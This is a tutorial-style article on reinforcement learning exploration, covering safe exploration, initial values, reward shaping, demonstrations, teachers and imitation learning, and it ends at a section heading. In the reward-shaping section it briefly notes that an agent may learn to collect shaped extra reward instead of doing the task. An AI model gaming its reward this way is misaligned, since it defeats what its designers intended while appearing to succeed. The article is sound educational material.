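# Reinforcement learning exploration guided by prior knowledge, demonstrations, teachers and measures of risk

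## What is exploration, and why would an agent need knowledge from outside?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, without being given the right answers. It acts, receives a number that reflects how well it did, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way.

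*Exploration* means taking actions that look second-best given what the agent knows so far, because the results may be informative. A program that never explores settles on the first thing that works. Blind exploration can take impractically long to find anything that works, and if the program controls a physical machine, it can wreck the machine in the process. People who already know something about the task can help with both problems by giving the program a good starting point, recording themselves doing the task, or supervising while it trains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) groups these three kinds of help with a fourth approach, in which a measure of risk sets the probability of trying each action.

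### A robot, a charger and a stairwell

Take a cleaning robot on a floor of six cells.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| **D** (start) | **E** (stairwell) | **F** (charger) |

The robot's control program is the *agent*. The cell the robot is in is the *state*, and every state allows four *actions* (up, down, left and right). A move into a wall leaves the robot in place. Reaching the charger gives a *reward* of 10 and ends the attempt, or *episode*. Every other move gives 0. The stairwell has no exit, so a robot that rolls into it gets no reward until someone carries it back to D for a new episode.

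A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward from a point in time onward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

On the safe route (up, right, right, down), the agent collects the reward of 10 on the fourth move, so with γ = 0.9 the return from D is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For a policy that takes the safe route, Q(C, down) is 10, Q(B, right) is 9, Q(A, right) is 8.1 and Q(D, up) is 7.29. Q(D, right), the value of moving straight into the stairwell, is 0.

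The agent has to find these numbers out. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps a table of estimates that all start at zero, and corrects one of them after each move. The correction depends on the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error: the gap between a Q-value and the better-informed estimate available one step later. If the move paid r and led to state s′, the TD error is

δ = r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) − Q(s, a)

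and the agent adds some fraction of δ, say half, to the old estimate. The first time the robot drives from C to the charger, δ is 10 and Q(C, down) rises from 0 to 5. On the next such trip the move from B to C has a TD error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and Q(B, right) rises to 2.25. Knowledge of the charger spreads backwards by about one cell per trip.

Now suppose the robot falls down the stairs on its first outing. The reward, the stairwell's Q-values and the old estimate are all 0, so δ is 0 and nothing in the table changes. The robot is just as likely to fall the next time. An engineer could attach a penalty of −10 to the stairwell, but the robot would still have to fall once to learn from it.

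### Rules for choosing what to try

The simplest rule is *greedy* exploration: always take the action with the highest current estimate, and break ties at random. A greedy agent tries new things only by accident, through ties or through randomness in its surroundings. *Epsilon-greedy* exploration adds deliberate randomness. With probability ε the agent picks any action at random, and otherwise it picks the greedy one, so with k actions

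probability of the greedy action = 1 − ε + ε/k, and of each other action = ε/k

*Boltzmann* exploration, also known as softmax, grades the actions by their estimates. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), with the sum over all actions b

where τ is a "temperature". A high τ makes the choice nearly uniform and a low τ makes it nearly greedy.

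These rules need a list of actions to choose from. When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, *Gaussian* exploration takes the current best value μ(s) and adds random noise from a bell curve:

a = μ(s) + noise, with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

The choice of rule matters a lot even once the estimates are right. At B the correct Q-values are 9 for right, 8.1 for up (which wastes a move against the wall), 7.29 for left and 0 for down into the stairwell. An epsilon-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 still picks the stairwell 2.5% of the time, because its random picks ignore the estimates. A Boltzmann robot picks it about once in 12,900 choices with τ = 1, but 13% of the time with τ = 10.

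Before any learning, though, all the Q-values are zero, so greedy, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration each choose every action with probability 25%. The Boltzmann rule can't yet protect the robot, because its protection depends on learned Q-values. A robot that moves at random from D reaches the charger in one episode out of eleven and ends up in the stairwell in the other ten. It therefore falls ten times on average before its first success, and it learns nothing from those falls if they carry no penalty.

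### The cost in time

Random exploration is much less likely to succeed on a longer route. In a corridor that requires 20 correct two-way choices in a row and sends the agent back to the start after any mistake, an agent choosing at random gets through with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 attempts. At ten attempts a second, the average wait is 29 hours with 20 choices and more than three years with 30.

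Theorists know this corridor as the combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons, and explains why Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration does no better than chance there. Every Q-value stays at zero until the agent happens to complete the whole sequence, so even the "greedy" choices are random. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) recounts Whitehead's 1991 proof that the number of observations such an agent needs grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) does the same calculation for a chain of states and argues that the chain represents *sparse reward* tasks in general, where the reward is zero almost everywhere. Its example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb, jump and fetch a key before scoring anything.

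The first success changes only the estimate for the last choice in the corridor, because every earlier cell still leads to a cell whose value is zero. The agent must then reach the last cell again by luck (one chance in 2¹⁹) to correct the estimate for the cell before it, and so on back to the start. It needs an expected 2,097,150 attempts in total before its greedy choice is right in every cell. Even then, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 chooses wrongly 5% of the time, so it completes only about 36% of its runs.

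But this does not show that the agent needs outside knowledge. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a combination lock to show that uniform random choice needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes for H steps, then proves that optimistic exploration needs only polynomially many. An optimistic agent adds a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried, so it seeks them out systematically. This works in the 20-choice corridor because an agent that remembers its mistakes and always heads for the nearest action it has not tried can make at most one mistake per choice. It therefore gets through by the 21st attempt at the latest.

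So the long learning time comes mostly from undirected exploration, and outside knowledge is one of several ways to reduce it. It remains attractive because a learning time that is polynomial in the number of states can still be impractically long when the states are camera images. Agent57, the first deep reinforcement learning system to beat the human average on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, needed several orders of magnitude more play than people do, as Hao and colleagues point out.

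### The cost in harm

García and Fernández's central argument for outside knowledge is that an agent relying on its own experience must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. Such mistakes do little harm in a simulator, but each one could destroy a physical robot, and a better search strategy cannot eliminate them. Their running example is a remote-controlled helicopter learning to hover, where epsilon-greedy exploration may cause repeated crashes.

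Some bad states are also *traps*, from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. The stairwell is one, and a crashed helicopter is another, since it cannot take off again. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning sets traps aside by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that each episode starts afresh. Benchmarks that include traps usually still reset the agent after each episode. One of the test environments in *ReversedQ* (2026) is a combination lock with two branches, which give rewards of 0.25 and 1 when completed. Any wrong action sends the agent to a "sink" state it cannot leave until the episode ends. The agent can fall into this sink thousands of times without lasting harm, but a hospital or a power grid has no such reset.

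García and Fernández argue that avoiding every undesirable situation in a high-risk environment is impossible without some external knowledge. An agent might generalise from a scrape against the banister to the greater danger of the stairs beyond, but only by assuming that scrapes predict falls. That assumption must have come from earlier falls or from a designer. The argument therefore seems right for the first catastrophe of its kind, and theorists have since turned versions of it into proofs that safe learning needs a mentor.

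An agent may need very little prior knowledge. Dario Amodei and colleagues, who made safe exploration one of the research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Almost any knowledge of tigers settles the question. They worried that common exploration rules don't use even that much. Epsilon-greedy explores by picking actions at random, and optimistic methods treat the unexplored as promising. They add that more sophisticated strategies, which follow one exploratory plan for a long time, could do more damage than random actions, because a bad plan carried out consistently can take the agent further into danger. The bias towards the unknown that saves time in the corridor would also lead an agent to unexplored hazards, such as stairwells.

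Engineers could already prevent some accidents by hard-coding exceptions to the learned policy. For example, a helicopter's software can override the policy near the ground and make the helicopter climb. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but that listing every way a power grid could fail is probably not feasible. It suggests six lines of research: objectives that account for risk, demonstrations, practice in simulation, free exploration inside a region known to be safe, a trusted policy that can rescue the agent, and human checks on dangerous actions. It warns that an agent may explore too often or too fast for a person to keep up with these checks.

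### Four ways to steer exploration

García and Fernández's classification is easiest to follow on the robot's floor.

A programmer who knows the building can provide *initial knowledge*, which is information put into the learner before it starts to act, as values, network weights or a starting policy. Setting Q(D, up) to 5 sends a greedy robot upwards on its first move. But the robot is still unsafe at B, where no initial values were set and it picks the stairwell one time in four. This is an example of the survey's general objection that exploration after the initial phase leads to states the initial knowledge does not cover.

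Alternatively, someone can drive the robot to the charger by remote control while the program records each state and action. The program can work out a policy from these *demonstrations* offline, before the robot drives itself, which is why García and Fernández regard the approach as safe. The quality of the recordings limits the quality of the policy, and the agent has no guidance in states that the recordings don't include.

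A *teacher* helps the robot while it trains. The teacher might be a person holding the remote control or a simple program, and García and Fernández stress that it need not be an expert at the task. The robot can ask for advice when it is unsure, or the teacher can step in unasked. Both arrangements can prevent a fall on the first day, but they depend on somebody noticing the danger in time, and constant watching takes a lot of effort.

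In *risk-directed exploration*, the agent keeps a measure of how dangerous or unpredictable each action is alongside its Q-value, and is less likely to choose risky actions. García and Fernández's survey does not class this as external knowledge. It puts initial knowledge, demonstrations and teacher advice in one branch of methods for changing exploration, and risk-directed exploration in another, because in the methods it reviews the agent learns the risk of an action from its own experience, just as it learns the Q-value. Until the risk estimate is roughly right, it does not protect the agent. If an engineer supplied the risk values beforehand, they would count as outside knowledge, so the classification depends on how people use the measure. García and Fernández suggest combining the branches, with a teacher guiding the agent early on until the learned measure is reliable enough to use.

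The word "bootstrap" has three senses here. García and Fernández say that initial knowledge "bootstraps" the learner, but in most of reinforcement learning, *bootstrapping* means updating one estimate from another, as when the TD error uses the Q-values of the next state. In statistics, it means resampling a data set to see how much an estimate varies. Bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm that keeps several separate Q-value estimates and picks one at random to follow for a whole episode, takes its name from the statistical sense.

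### Changing the exploration or changing the objective

All four methods keep the goal of maximizing expected return and change only how the agent gathers experience. The other half of García and Fernández's survey covers methods that change the goal itself. The survey uses an example from Heger (1994) in which two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. The first is better by the ordinary criterion, but its worst-case return is only 44 + 2γ, while the second never returns less than 310 + 2γ. An agent with a worst-case objective therefore settles permanently on the second policy. An agent that explores cautiously but has an ordinary objective might avoid the first policy while it learns, but would still judge it better in the end.

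García and Fernández acknowledge that the distinction is not strict, because an agent with a new objective also explores differently. It is still useful, because most methods that change the objective are meant to produce a safe policy at the *end* of training, and the agent may run into danger repeatedly before it learns what the new objective penalises. The new objective can also fail to penalise the danger. García and Fernández cite a grid from Geibel and Wysotzki in which entering an error state gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The returns of a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible vary no more than those of a policy that heads for the goal, so penalising variance gives the agent no reason to avoid the error states. Likewise, penalising variance would not discourage the cleaning robot from driving into the stairwell every time, because the outcome is predictable.

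Since 2015 research on safe reinforcement learning has moved towards one kind of changed objective, the constraint. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the prevalent formalism of recent years and build their account around it. The agent receives costs as well as rewards, and the problem becomes

maximise the expected return J(π), subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i

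where π is the policy, Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i, and dᵢ is a limit that the designer chooses. Charge the robot 1 for entering the stairwell, set the limit at 0.01, and (ignoring discounting) it may fall in at most one episode in a hundred. Kushwaha and colleagues also point to recent reviews by Wachi and colleagues, who compare ways of writing the constraints down, and by Brunke and colleagues, who cover robotics.

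A constraint defines harm explicitly, which a worst-case or variance objective often fails to do, but it doesn't necessarily protect the agent *during* training. In a common training method, the algorithm subtracts a weighted penalty for harm from the reward. The weight rises when the policy exceeds its harm limit and falls when the policy stays below it. A robot that starts with a low weight therefore has to fall more than the limit allows before the weight is high enough to deter it. Designers can instead require that no single step ever break the limit, but Kushwaha and colleagues call such hard constraints challenging for learning, and note that engineers often enforce them from outside, with a filter that checks each action before the machine carries it out. Someone has to give that filter information about hazards, such as where the stairs are.

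## When is a good starting point enough for greedy exploration to work?

The easiest way to give a learner outside knowledge is to change its initial value estimates. But a greedy learner tests an estimate only by acting on it, so it never corrects some of the mistakes in them.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions that yield rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. After each try, it corrects its estimate of that action's reward by half the error.

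| Starting value of the better action (truly 1.0) | Starting value of the worse action (truly 0.6) | What a greedy agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | never tries the better action |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | takes the better action at once |
| 0.65 | 0.9 | tries the worse action three times, then switches for good |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | settles on the worse action |

In the first row, the agent takes the worse action, receives 0.6 and raises its estimate of that action from 0.5 to 0.55. The estimate keeps climbing towards 0.6 and never drops to the better action's 0.2, so the agent never switches. In the third row, the worse action's estimate falls to 0.75, 0.675 and then 0.638, which is below the better action's 0.65. When rewards are steady, the agent finds the better action if that action's starting estimate is above either the worse action's starting estimate or the worse action's true value.

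The starting values can be quite inaccurate, as long as they are too high rather than too low. A greedy agent takes actions it overestimates and corrects those estimates from the results, but it doesn't take actions it underestimates, so those estimates stay wrong.

Noisy rewards make things worse. Suppose the better action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, which still averages 1.0, and the agent starts from the good values of 0.8 and 0.5. If the first reward is 0, as it is for half of such agents, the estimate for the better action drops to 0.4 and the agent never tries it again. The rest eventually abandon it too, because three zeros in a row would lower any estimate they could reach by enough to make them switch. An epsilon-greedy agent would keep returning to the better action.

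### Optimistic values and the stairwell

The standard remedy is to start every estimate at or above the highest value any action could have. The agent then tries each action until experience lowers its estimate. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, cites results by Koenig and Simmons showing that either optimistic starting values or a bonus for seldom-tried actions can cut the time to find a goal from exponential to polynomial in deterministic environments.

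Suppose every Q-value on the cleaning robot's floor starts at 10, the most any move can be worth, and the stairwell ends the episode with a value of 0. At D, moving up or bumping into a wall lowers that action's estimate to 9.5, and falling lowers it to 5. Since all these estimates are below 10, the greedy robot tries all four actions at D, including the fall, before repeating any. It falls once from D and, by the same reasoning, once from B. After that it never falls, because the estimates for the right moves can't drop below their true values of 7.29 and 9. Its two falls compare well with the randomly moving robot's average of ten.

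But with optimistic values those two falls are certain, so a robot that can't survive one fall will be destroyed. If the programmer instead enters 5 for each of the four moves on the safe route and 0 for everything else, the robot drives straight to the charger on its first attempt and never falls. These values are wrong, but they correctly rank the moves on the safe route above the others, and the robot never tries a move valued at 0.

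*Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (Smart, 2002) uses this asymmetry for safety. An operator drives the robot to important places and assigns invented rewards to them. Smart advises making the invented reward for a bad place lower than anything the robot could really experience. He points out that experience will correct an invented good value, but a bad one will remain because the robot will not go there. The same kind of underestimate can keep a robot off the stairs or hide the best action, and the two cases can't be told apart from the values alone, so someone has to know which places are dangerous.

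### Reward shaping as a choice of starting values

Many designers put their hints into the reward instead, which is called *reward shaping*. Careless hints can backfire, because an agent may learn to collect the extra reward rather than do the task. Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe form in 1999. The designer chooses a "potential" Φ(s) for each state, which is a guess at how promising it is, and every move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

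F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that goes round in a circle gains nothing from this, and under standard conditions the best policy stays the same.

Wiewiora's note, which first appeared in 2003, proves that for Q-learning, adding this extra reward is equivalent to adding Φ(s) to the starting Q-values. It compares a learner that receives the extra reward and starts from Q₀(s, a) with one that receives only the ordinary reward and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both learn from the same sequence of experiences, the second learner's values Q′(s, a) always equal Q(s, a) + Φ(s), where Q(s, a) are the first learner's values.

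This is true at the start. Suppose it is true just before a move from s to s′ that pays r. The first learner's TD error is

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over all actions b. The second learner's TD error is

δ′ = r + γ max Q′(s′, b) − Q′(s, a)
= r + γ max [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)
= δ

The last step works because Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so it can be taken outside the maximum. Both learners add the same amount to their tables, so the claim still holds after the move. They also choose actions in the same way, because greedy, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration depend only on the differences between action values in a state, and Φ(s) shifts all of those values equally.

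The proof also shows that shaping is limited because a potential ranks states but not actions. Even if the cleaning robot's potential is the true value of every cell, all four actions at D start with equal values, so its first move there still has a one in four chance of ending in the stairwell. The potential helps only after the fall, which now produces a TD error of −7.29 instead of 0, so the robot learns from it.

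*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this perfect-potential case on a 25-by-25 grid. The best action in each state has a shaped value of 0 and all others have negative values, but the starting Q-values determine whether the agent can use this. If they are 0, trying the best action doesn't change its estimate, so it stays tied with every untried action. If they are slightly below 0, the best action's estimate rises on the first try and the agent keeps choosing it.

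At B, the robot's four shaped values are 0, −0.9, −1.71 and −9. A greedy robot whose initial values are 0 and that breaks ties at random will eventually try the stairs. If its initial values are −0.5, it stops experimenting once it has moved right, so it has an even chance of never falling from B. Mild pessimism is faster and safer here because the potential already contains the knowledge that optimistic exploration would have to gather.

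*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cautions that the equivalence holds only if both learners see the same sequence of samples. It also cites Dann and colleagues (2022), who found that the learning speed of epsilon-greedy agents depends on how optimistic the starting values are relative to the potential, and not directly on shaping.

Wiewiora advises skipping shaping when the learner uses a table and writing in the starting values directly. But García and Fernández object that an agent with a more complex representation may be very difficult or impossible to initialise. A neural network, for example, has no cell for Q(D, up), and training it to output 5 there also changes its outputs for other states and actions. Shaping is one way around this, because any function of the state can serve as a potential. The other is to fit the representation to examples.

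### Fitting the first estimates to examples

*Integrating Guidance into Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Driessens and Džeroski, 2004) did this for a simulated world of ten blocks, which has about 59 million states. One task was to put every block on the floor. Only one state satisfies that goal, and the agent earned a reward of 1 only if it reached it in the fewest possible moves. Even one move from the goal, the agent has 73 actions to choose from, so an agent that moves at random almost never earns the reward.

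Their method works in three steps:

1. A ready-made policy plays the first episodes while the program records states, actions and rewards.
2. The program works out a target for each recorded move (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action), and a regression algorithm fits a function to these targets. The result is a partial Q-function, which is reasonable near the recorded moves and unreliable elsewhere.
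3. The agent takes over, using Boltzmann exploration on the predicted values.

The results depended heavily on the regression algorithm. With an algorithm that predicted values from the most similar stored examples, five demonstrations could be enough for a nearly optimal policy. An algorithm that built a decision tree learned nothing useful from 100 demonstrations. It needed 500, and then improved very little through its own exploration. On another task, placing one particular block on another, demonstrations helped both algorithms, but neither reached the optimal policy.

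On an easier stacking task, the decision-tree learner made no progress while it was receiving 100 optimal demonstrations. Driessens and Džeroski attribute this to the algorithm's reliance on significant differences between examples to generalise. They suggest that mixing perfect examples with more or less random ones makes it easier to tell good actions from bad.

Smart came to a similar view with a real robot. *Practical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2000) introduced HEDGER, an algorithm that estimates Q-values for continuous states and actions by fitting a local linear model to nearby recorded points. If a query lies outside the cloud of those points, HEDGER returns "don't know" instead of extrapolating. This partly addresses the problem, raised in the survey, of states that the initial knowledge does not cover, since the robot can at least detect that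 it has reached one. It can then fall back on a simple controller if the programmer supplied one.

In the first phase of training, that controller or a person with a joystick drives the robot while HEDGER learns from the resulting experience. The program delays its updates until the robot reaches a reward and then makes them in reverse order, so a single run carries the value of the goal back to the start. In the second phase, the robot acts on the learned values.

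Smart tested this in a corridor, with a reward of 10 at the far end and nothing elsewhere. The robot learned only to steer. The example controller took 110 steps on average and 92 at best, while careful driving by hand took 72. After the robot had watched only five runs, its learned policy was better on average than the best example. The policy got worse when it first took control, then recovered, and was close to 72 steps after 35 more runs.

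The examples were deliberately imperfect. Smart varied how sharply the controller turned, and the joystick driver added wiggles and wrong turns. This let the robot compare different actions in the same situation. The examples mattered a great deal. In a simulated version of another task, driving to a target point, a learner without examples succeeded in fewer than half its runs from one metre away and fewer than 30% from three metres.

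Neither of these learners was purely greedy after its good start. The blocks-world agent used Boltzmann exploration, and the corridor robot added a little random noise to one action in five. The experiments therefore support combining a good start with mild exploration, which is a weaker claim than that a good start is enough for purely greedy exploration to work.

### Starting from a policy that already flies

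A designer can also supply a complete policy. In *neuroevolution*, a program keeps a population of neural networks that each serve as a policy. It lets each network act for an episode, discards the poor ones and replaces them with altered or recombined copies of the good ones. The designer can seed the population by including networks that already imitate a working controller.

The Reinforcement Learning Competitions of 2008 and 2009 publicly tested this with a simulated helicopter. The agent tries to hover at a fixed point for ten minutes, adjusting four controls ten times a second. Its reward is always negative and falls with the square of its deviation from the target state. The helicopter crashes if it drifts more than 20 metres, moves faster than 5 metres a second along any axis, spins too fast or tilts more than 30 degrees. The penalty for a crash is the same as for the worst possible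 flying over the remaining time. In 2008 each test run had a different steady wind, unknown to the agent, and lasted 1,000 episodes. The organisers supplied a baseline controller that never crashed but hovered badly.

The team that won in 2008 compared seeded and unseeded populations, with 100 evolutionary runs for each method. The baseline controller was a simple linear rule, so the team could make its larger networks reproduce it exactly by setting the connections to pass signals straight through. The seeded populations started with much better scores and improved faster. With the simplest networks, seeded and unseeded populations ended with almost the same scores, so seeding saved time without limiting the result. Most unseeded runs with the larger networks also caught up, but a few settled on very bad policies.

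Evolution still took tens of thousands of episodes, and many of the policies it tried crashed the helicopter. The winners therefore evolved their policies before the test, one for each of ten practice winds. In every test run, they flew each policy for one episode, then used the one with the best score for the remaining 990. This is almost purely greedy exploration from ten good starting points. The helicopter never crashed in these runs, and every rival lost at least a hundred times as much reward.

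*Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Martín H. and de Lope, 2009) describes a method built for the same competition. According to García and Fernández, the method put several teacher policies in the first population and allowed only slight changes to them. The Madrid team behind it evolved its networks during the test episodes. The team kept pace with the winners for about a third of the test, but crashed three times in all and came fourth. García and Fernández credit the method with winning in 2009, but the winner that year was an updated version.

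In 2009 the wind changed during the flight, and policies evolved for one practice wind crashed in about 10% of runs under the others. The previous winners combined their two safest policies with new ones evolved in a learned simulation, and added a backup policy that took over when the helicopter strayed. They had the best score in 19 of 20 test runs. In the last run the helicopter strayed under a new policy, the backup failed to recover it, and they missed first place because of the crash. They had evolved the backup to hover well in still air. When they replaced it with the organisers' clumsy baseline, the helicopter didn't crash in 300 further runs.

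So greedy selection among ready-made policies worked when every candidate could survive any condition the agent might try it in. The same team later randomised the helicopter's own dynamics so widely that no single policy was safe everywhere, and the approach was no longer feasible.

### When the surroundings do the exploring

In some problems a greedy agent needs neither optimism nor a good start. A *contextual bandit* is a problem in which the agent sees some information about a case (the context), picks an action and receives a reward, and its choice has no influence on which case comes next. A doctor who chooses between two treatments for a stream of patients faces a problem of this kind. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, assume that treatment i yields

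reward = Xᵀβᵢ + noise

where X is a list of the patient's characteristics and βᵢ is an unknown list of weights. The greedy algorithm estimates the weights by ordinary regression and always picks the treatment with the higher predicted reward.

Their main condition is *covariate diversity*. There must be a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every direction u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀

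The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the patients on one side of a dividing plane. When u is the difference between the two estimated weight lists, the greedy algorithm gives these patients the first treatment. The condition requires that this group is never empty and still varies in every characteristic, however wrong the estimates are.

Each treatment therefore goes to at least a fixed share of patients (λ₀ divided by the square of the largest possible length of X). Those patients are varied enough for the regression to recover the true weights, so the estimates converge and mistakes become rare. The theorem also requires bounded contexts and weights, and a limit on how many patients are near the point where both treatments are equally good. With two treatments, the total *regret*, or reward lost compared with a doctor who knew the weights from the start, then grows only as log T over T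 patients, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve. Going from a thousand patients to a million roughly doubles this loss.

The condition fails for the choice between 1.0 and 0.6, which is a contextual bandit where every context is the number 1. Taking u = −1 leaves no patients on the chosen side, so λ₀ would have to be 0. The condition also fails whenever one characteristic is a constant, and regressions usually use a constant to represent a treatment's general effect on everybody. If the first few results make a treatment look worse for everyone, a greedy doctor may never prescribe it again.

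With more than two treatments, or without patient diversity, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy algorithm succeeds with some probability. When it fails, its losses can grow in proportion to the number of patients. They therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy, keeps testing whether each treatment is receiving varied enough patients, and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if not.

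Later results in this setting favor greedy choice. Bastani and colleagues report a study by Bietti and colleagues (2018) in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of algorithms that explore on more than 400 of 524 data sets. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that, under diversity conditions, greedy choice almost matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

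These results don't carry over to the cleaning robot. Patients keep arriving whatever the doctor prescribes, but the robot's own moves determine which cells it sees. If the robot wrongly believes that up is a bad move from D, it never reaches A, because nothing in its surroundings will take it there.

### Does the starting point set a ceiling?

Initial knowledge does not always limit the learner to what its teachers knew, though this is a common objection to it. Smart's robot did better than every run it was shown. The limit does appear in the first row of the table above, where the agent is stuck at 0.6 because of a bad guess about 1.0.

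The best-known test is Go. DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, so learning from human examples had not limited it to human level. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started from random play, given only the rules, and after three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

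That score is weak evidence about the effect of the starting point, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better training method. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it used the same network design and learning algorithm as Zero but started from human games. After 40 days of training, Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. The human start may have weakened Master, but Master also relied on hand-designed features that Zero did not use, so the match alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

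Go also suits a learner that starts from nothing. A lost game wastes only computing time, the next one starts from an empty board, and the simulator is perfect. AlphaGo Zero was not greedy during training either, because it added random noise to its search to keep trying unlikely moves. Engineers who lack a perfect simulator usually start with some prior knowledge, such as a value function pretrained on recorded data or, for language tasks, a pretrained language model. A poor start limits such a learner only if it never tries the actions it underestimates, and how often it can try them depends on how serious a mistake would be.

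## How far can an agent get on a fixed set of demonstrations alone?

If a mistake would be serious enough, an engineer may not want the agent to act until it has a complete policy. The agent must then learn that policy from recordings of someone who can already do the task.

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward and no exploration. Dean Pomerleau used it in the late 1980s to train a neural network to steer a vehicle, and it is still the most widely used way to learn from recorded demonstrations.

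### Why small errors grow

Unlike in most supervised learning, a cloned policy's mistakes affect its later inputs, because its actions determine which states it sees. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* with Super Tux Kart, a racing game on a track that floats in space. They trained a linear policy to predict a person's steering from a shrunken image of the screen. The clone kept falling off the track, and recording more laps didn't help, because the person's laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

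The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings had no examples of being pressed against one. The clone often ended up in that position and stayed there.

Ross and Bagnell had already put a bound on the damage. Suppose an attempt lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

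cost of the clone ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

Over T steps along the demonstrator's route, a clone with error rate ε makes Tε mistakes on average. In the worst case, the first mistake ruins every remaining step, for a loss of up to T. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1, so the expected extra loss is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. In general the bound is T²ε, so doubling the task's length quadruples it.

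Some problems are this bad. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. A wrong symbol makes the following ones wrong too, until a second mistake cancels the first. A program that averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 symbols when it is given the correct previous symbol averages 4.7 when it has to rely on its own previous prediction.

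### Asking for answers in the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program fits a first policy to the recording.
2. That policy takes control, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those states.
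4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier ones, fits a new policy to the whole collection and returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the policy that performs best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.

The guarantee depends on how expensive a single mistake is. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A policy with error rate ε then satisfies

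cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

With u = 1, an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds at most 0.1, compared with 10 for cloning. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because ε is now the error rate in the states that the *learner* reaches, which may be harder to get right. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

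The bound is much weaker when there are traps, because an expert's advice on how to recover can't help in a state that has no exit. Suppose the cleaning robot has 100 steps, and each step before it reaches the charger has a cost of 1. Bumping into a wall wastes one step, but driving into the stairwell raises the total cost from 4 to 100, so u is 96 and the bound is 9.6, hardly better than the bound for cloning.

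In the racing game, where a fall does little harm, DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15. In Mario it travelled about 3,000 units on stages about 4,250 units long, and learned to free itself from obstacles. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read words letter by letter and used each guess to help identify the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6% when the program trained on correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger.

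But DAgger does not learn from a fixed set of demonstrations. It needs an expert who keeps answering queries, and it has to run half-trained policies. Answering queries may also cost more than recording demonstrations. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) accounts for this difference with methods that query the expert about single states and can spend part of the labelling budget on recorded demonstrations first.

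### A better bound for plain cloning

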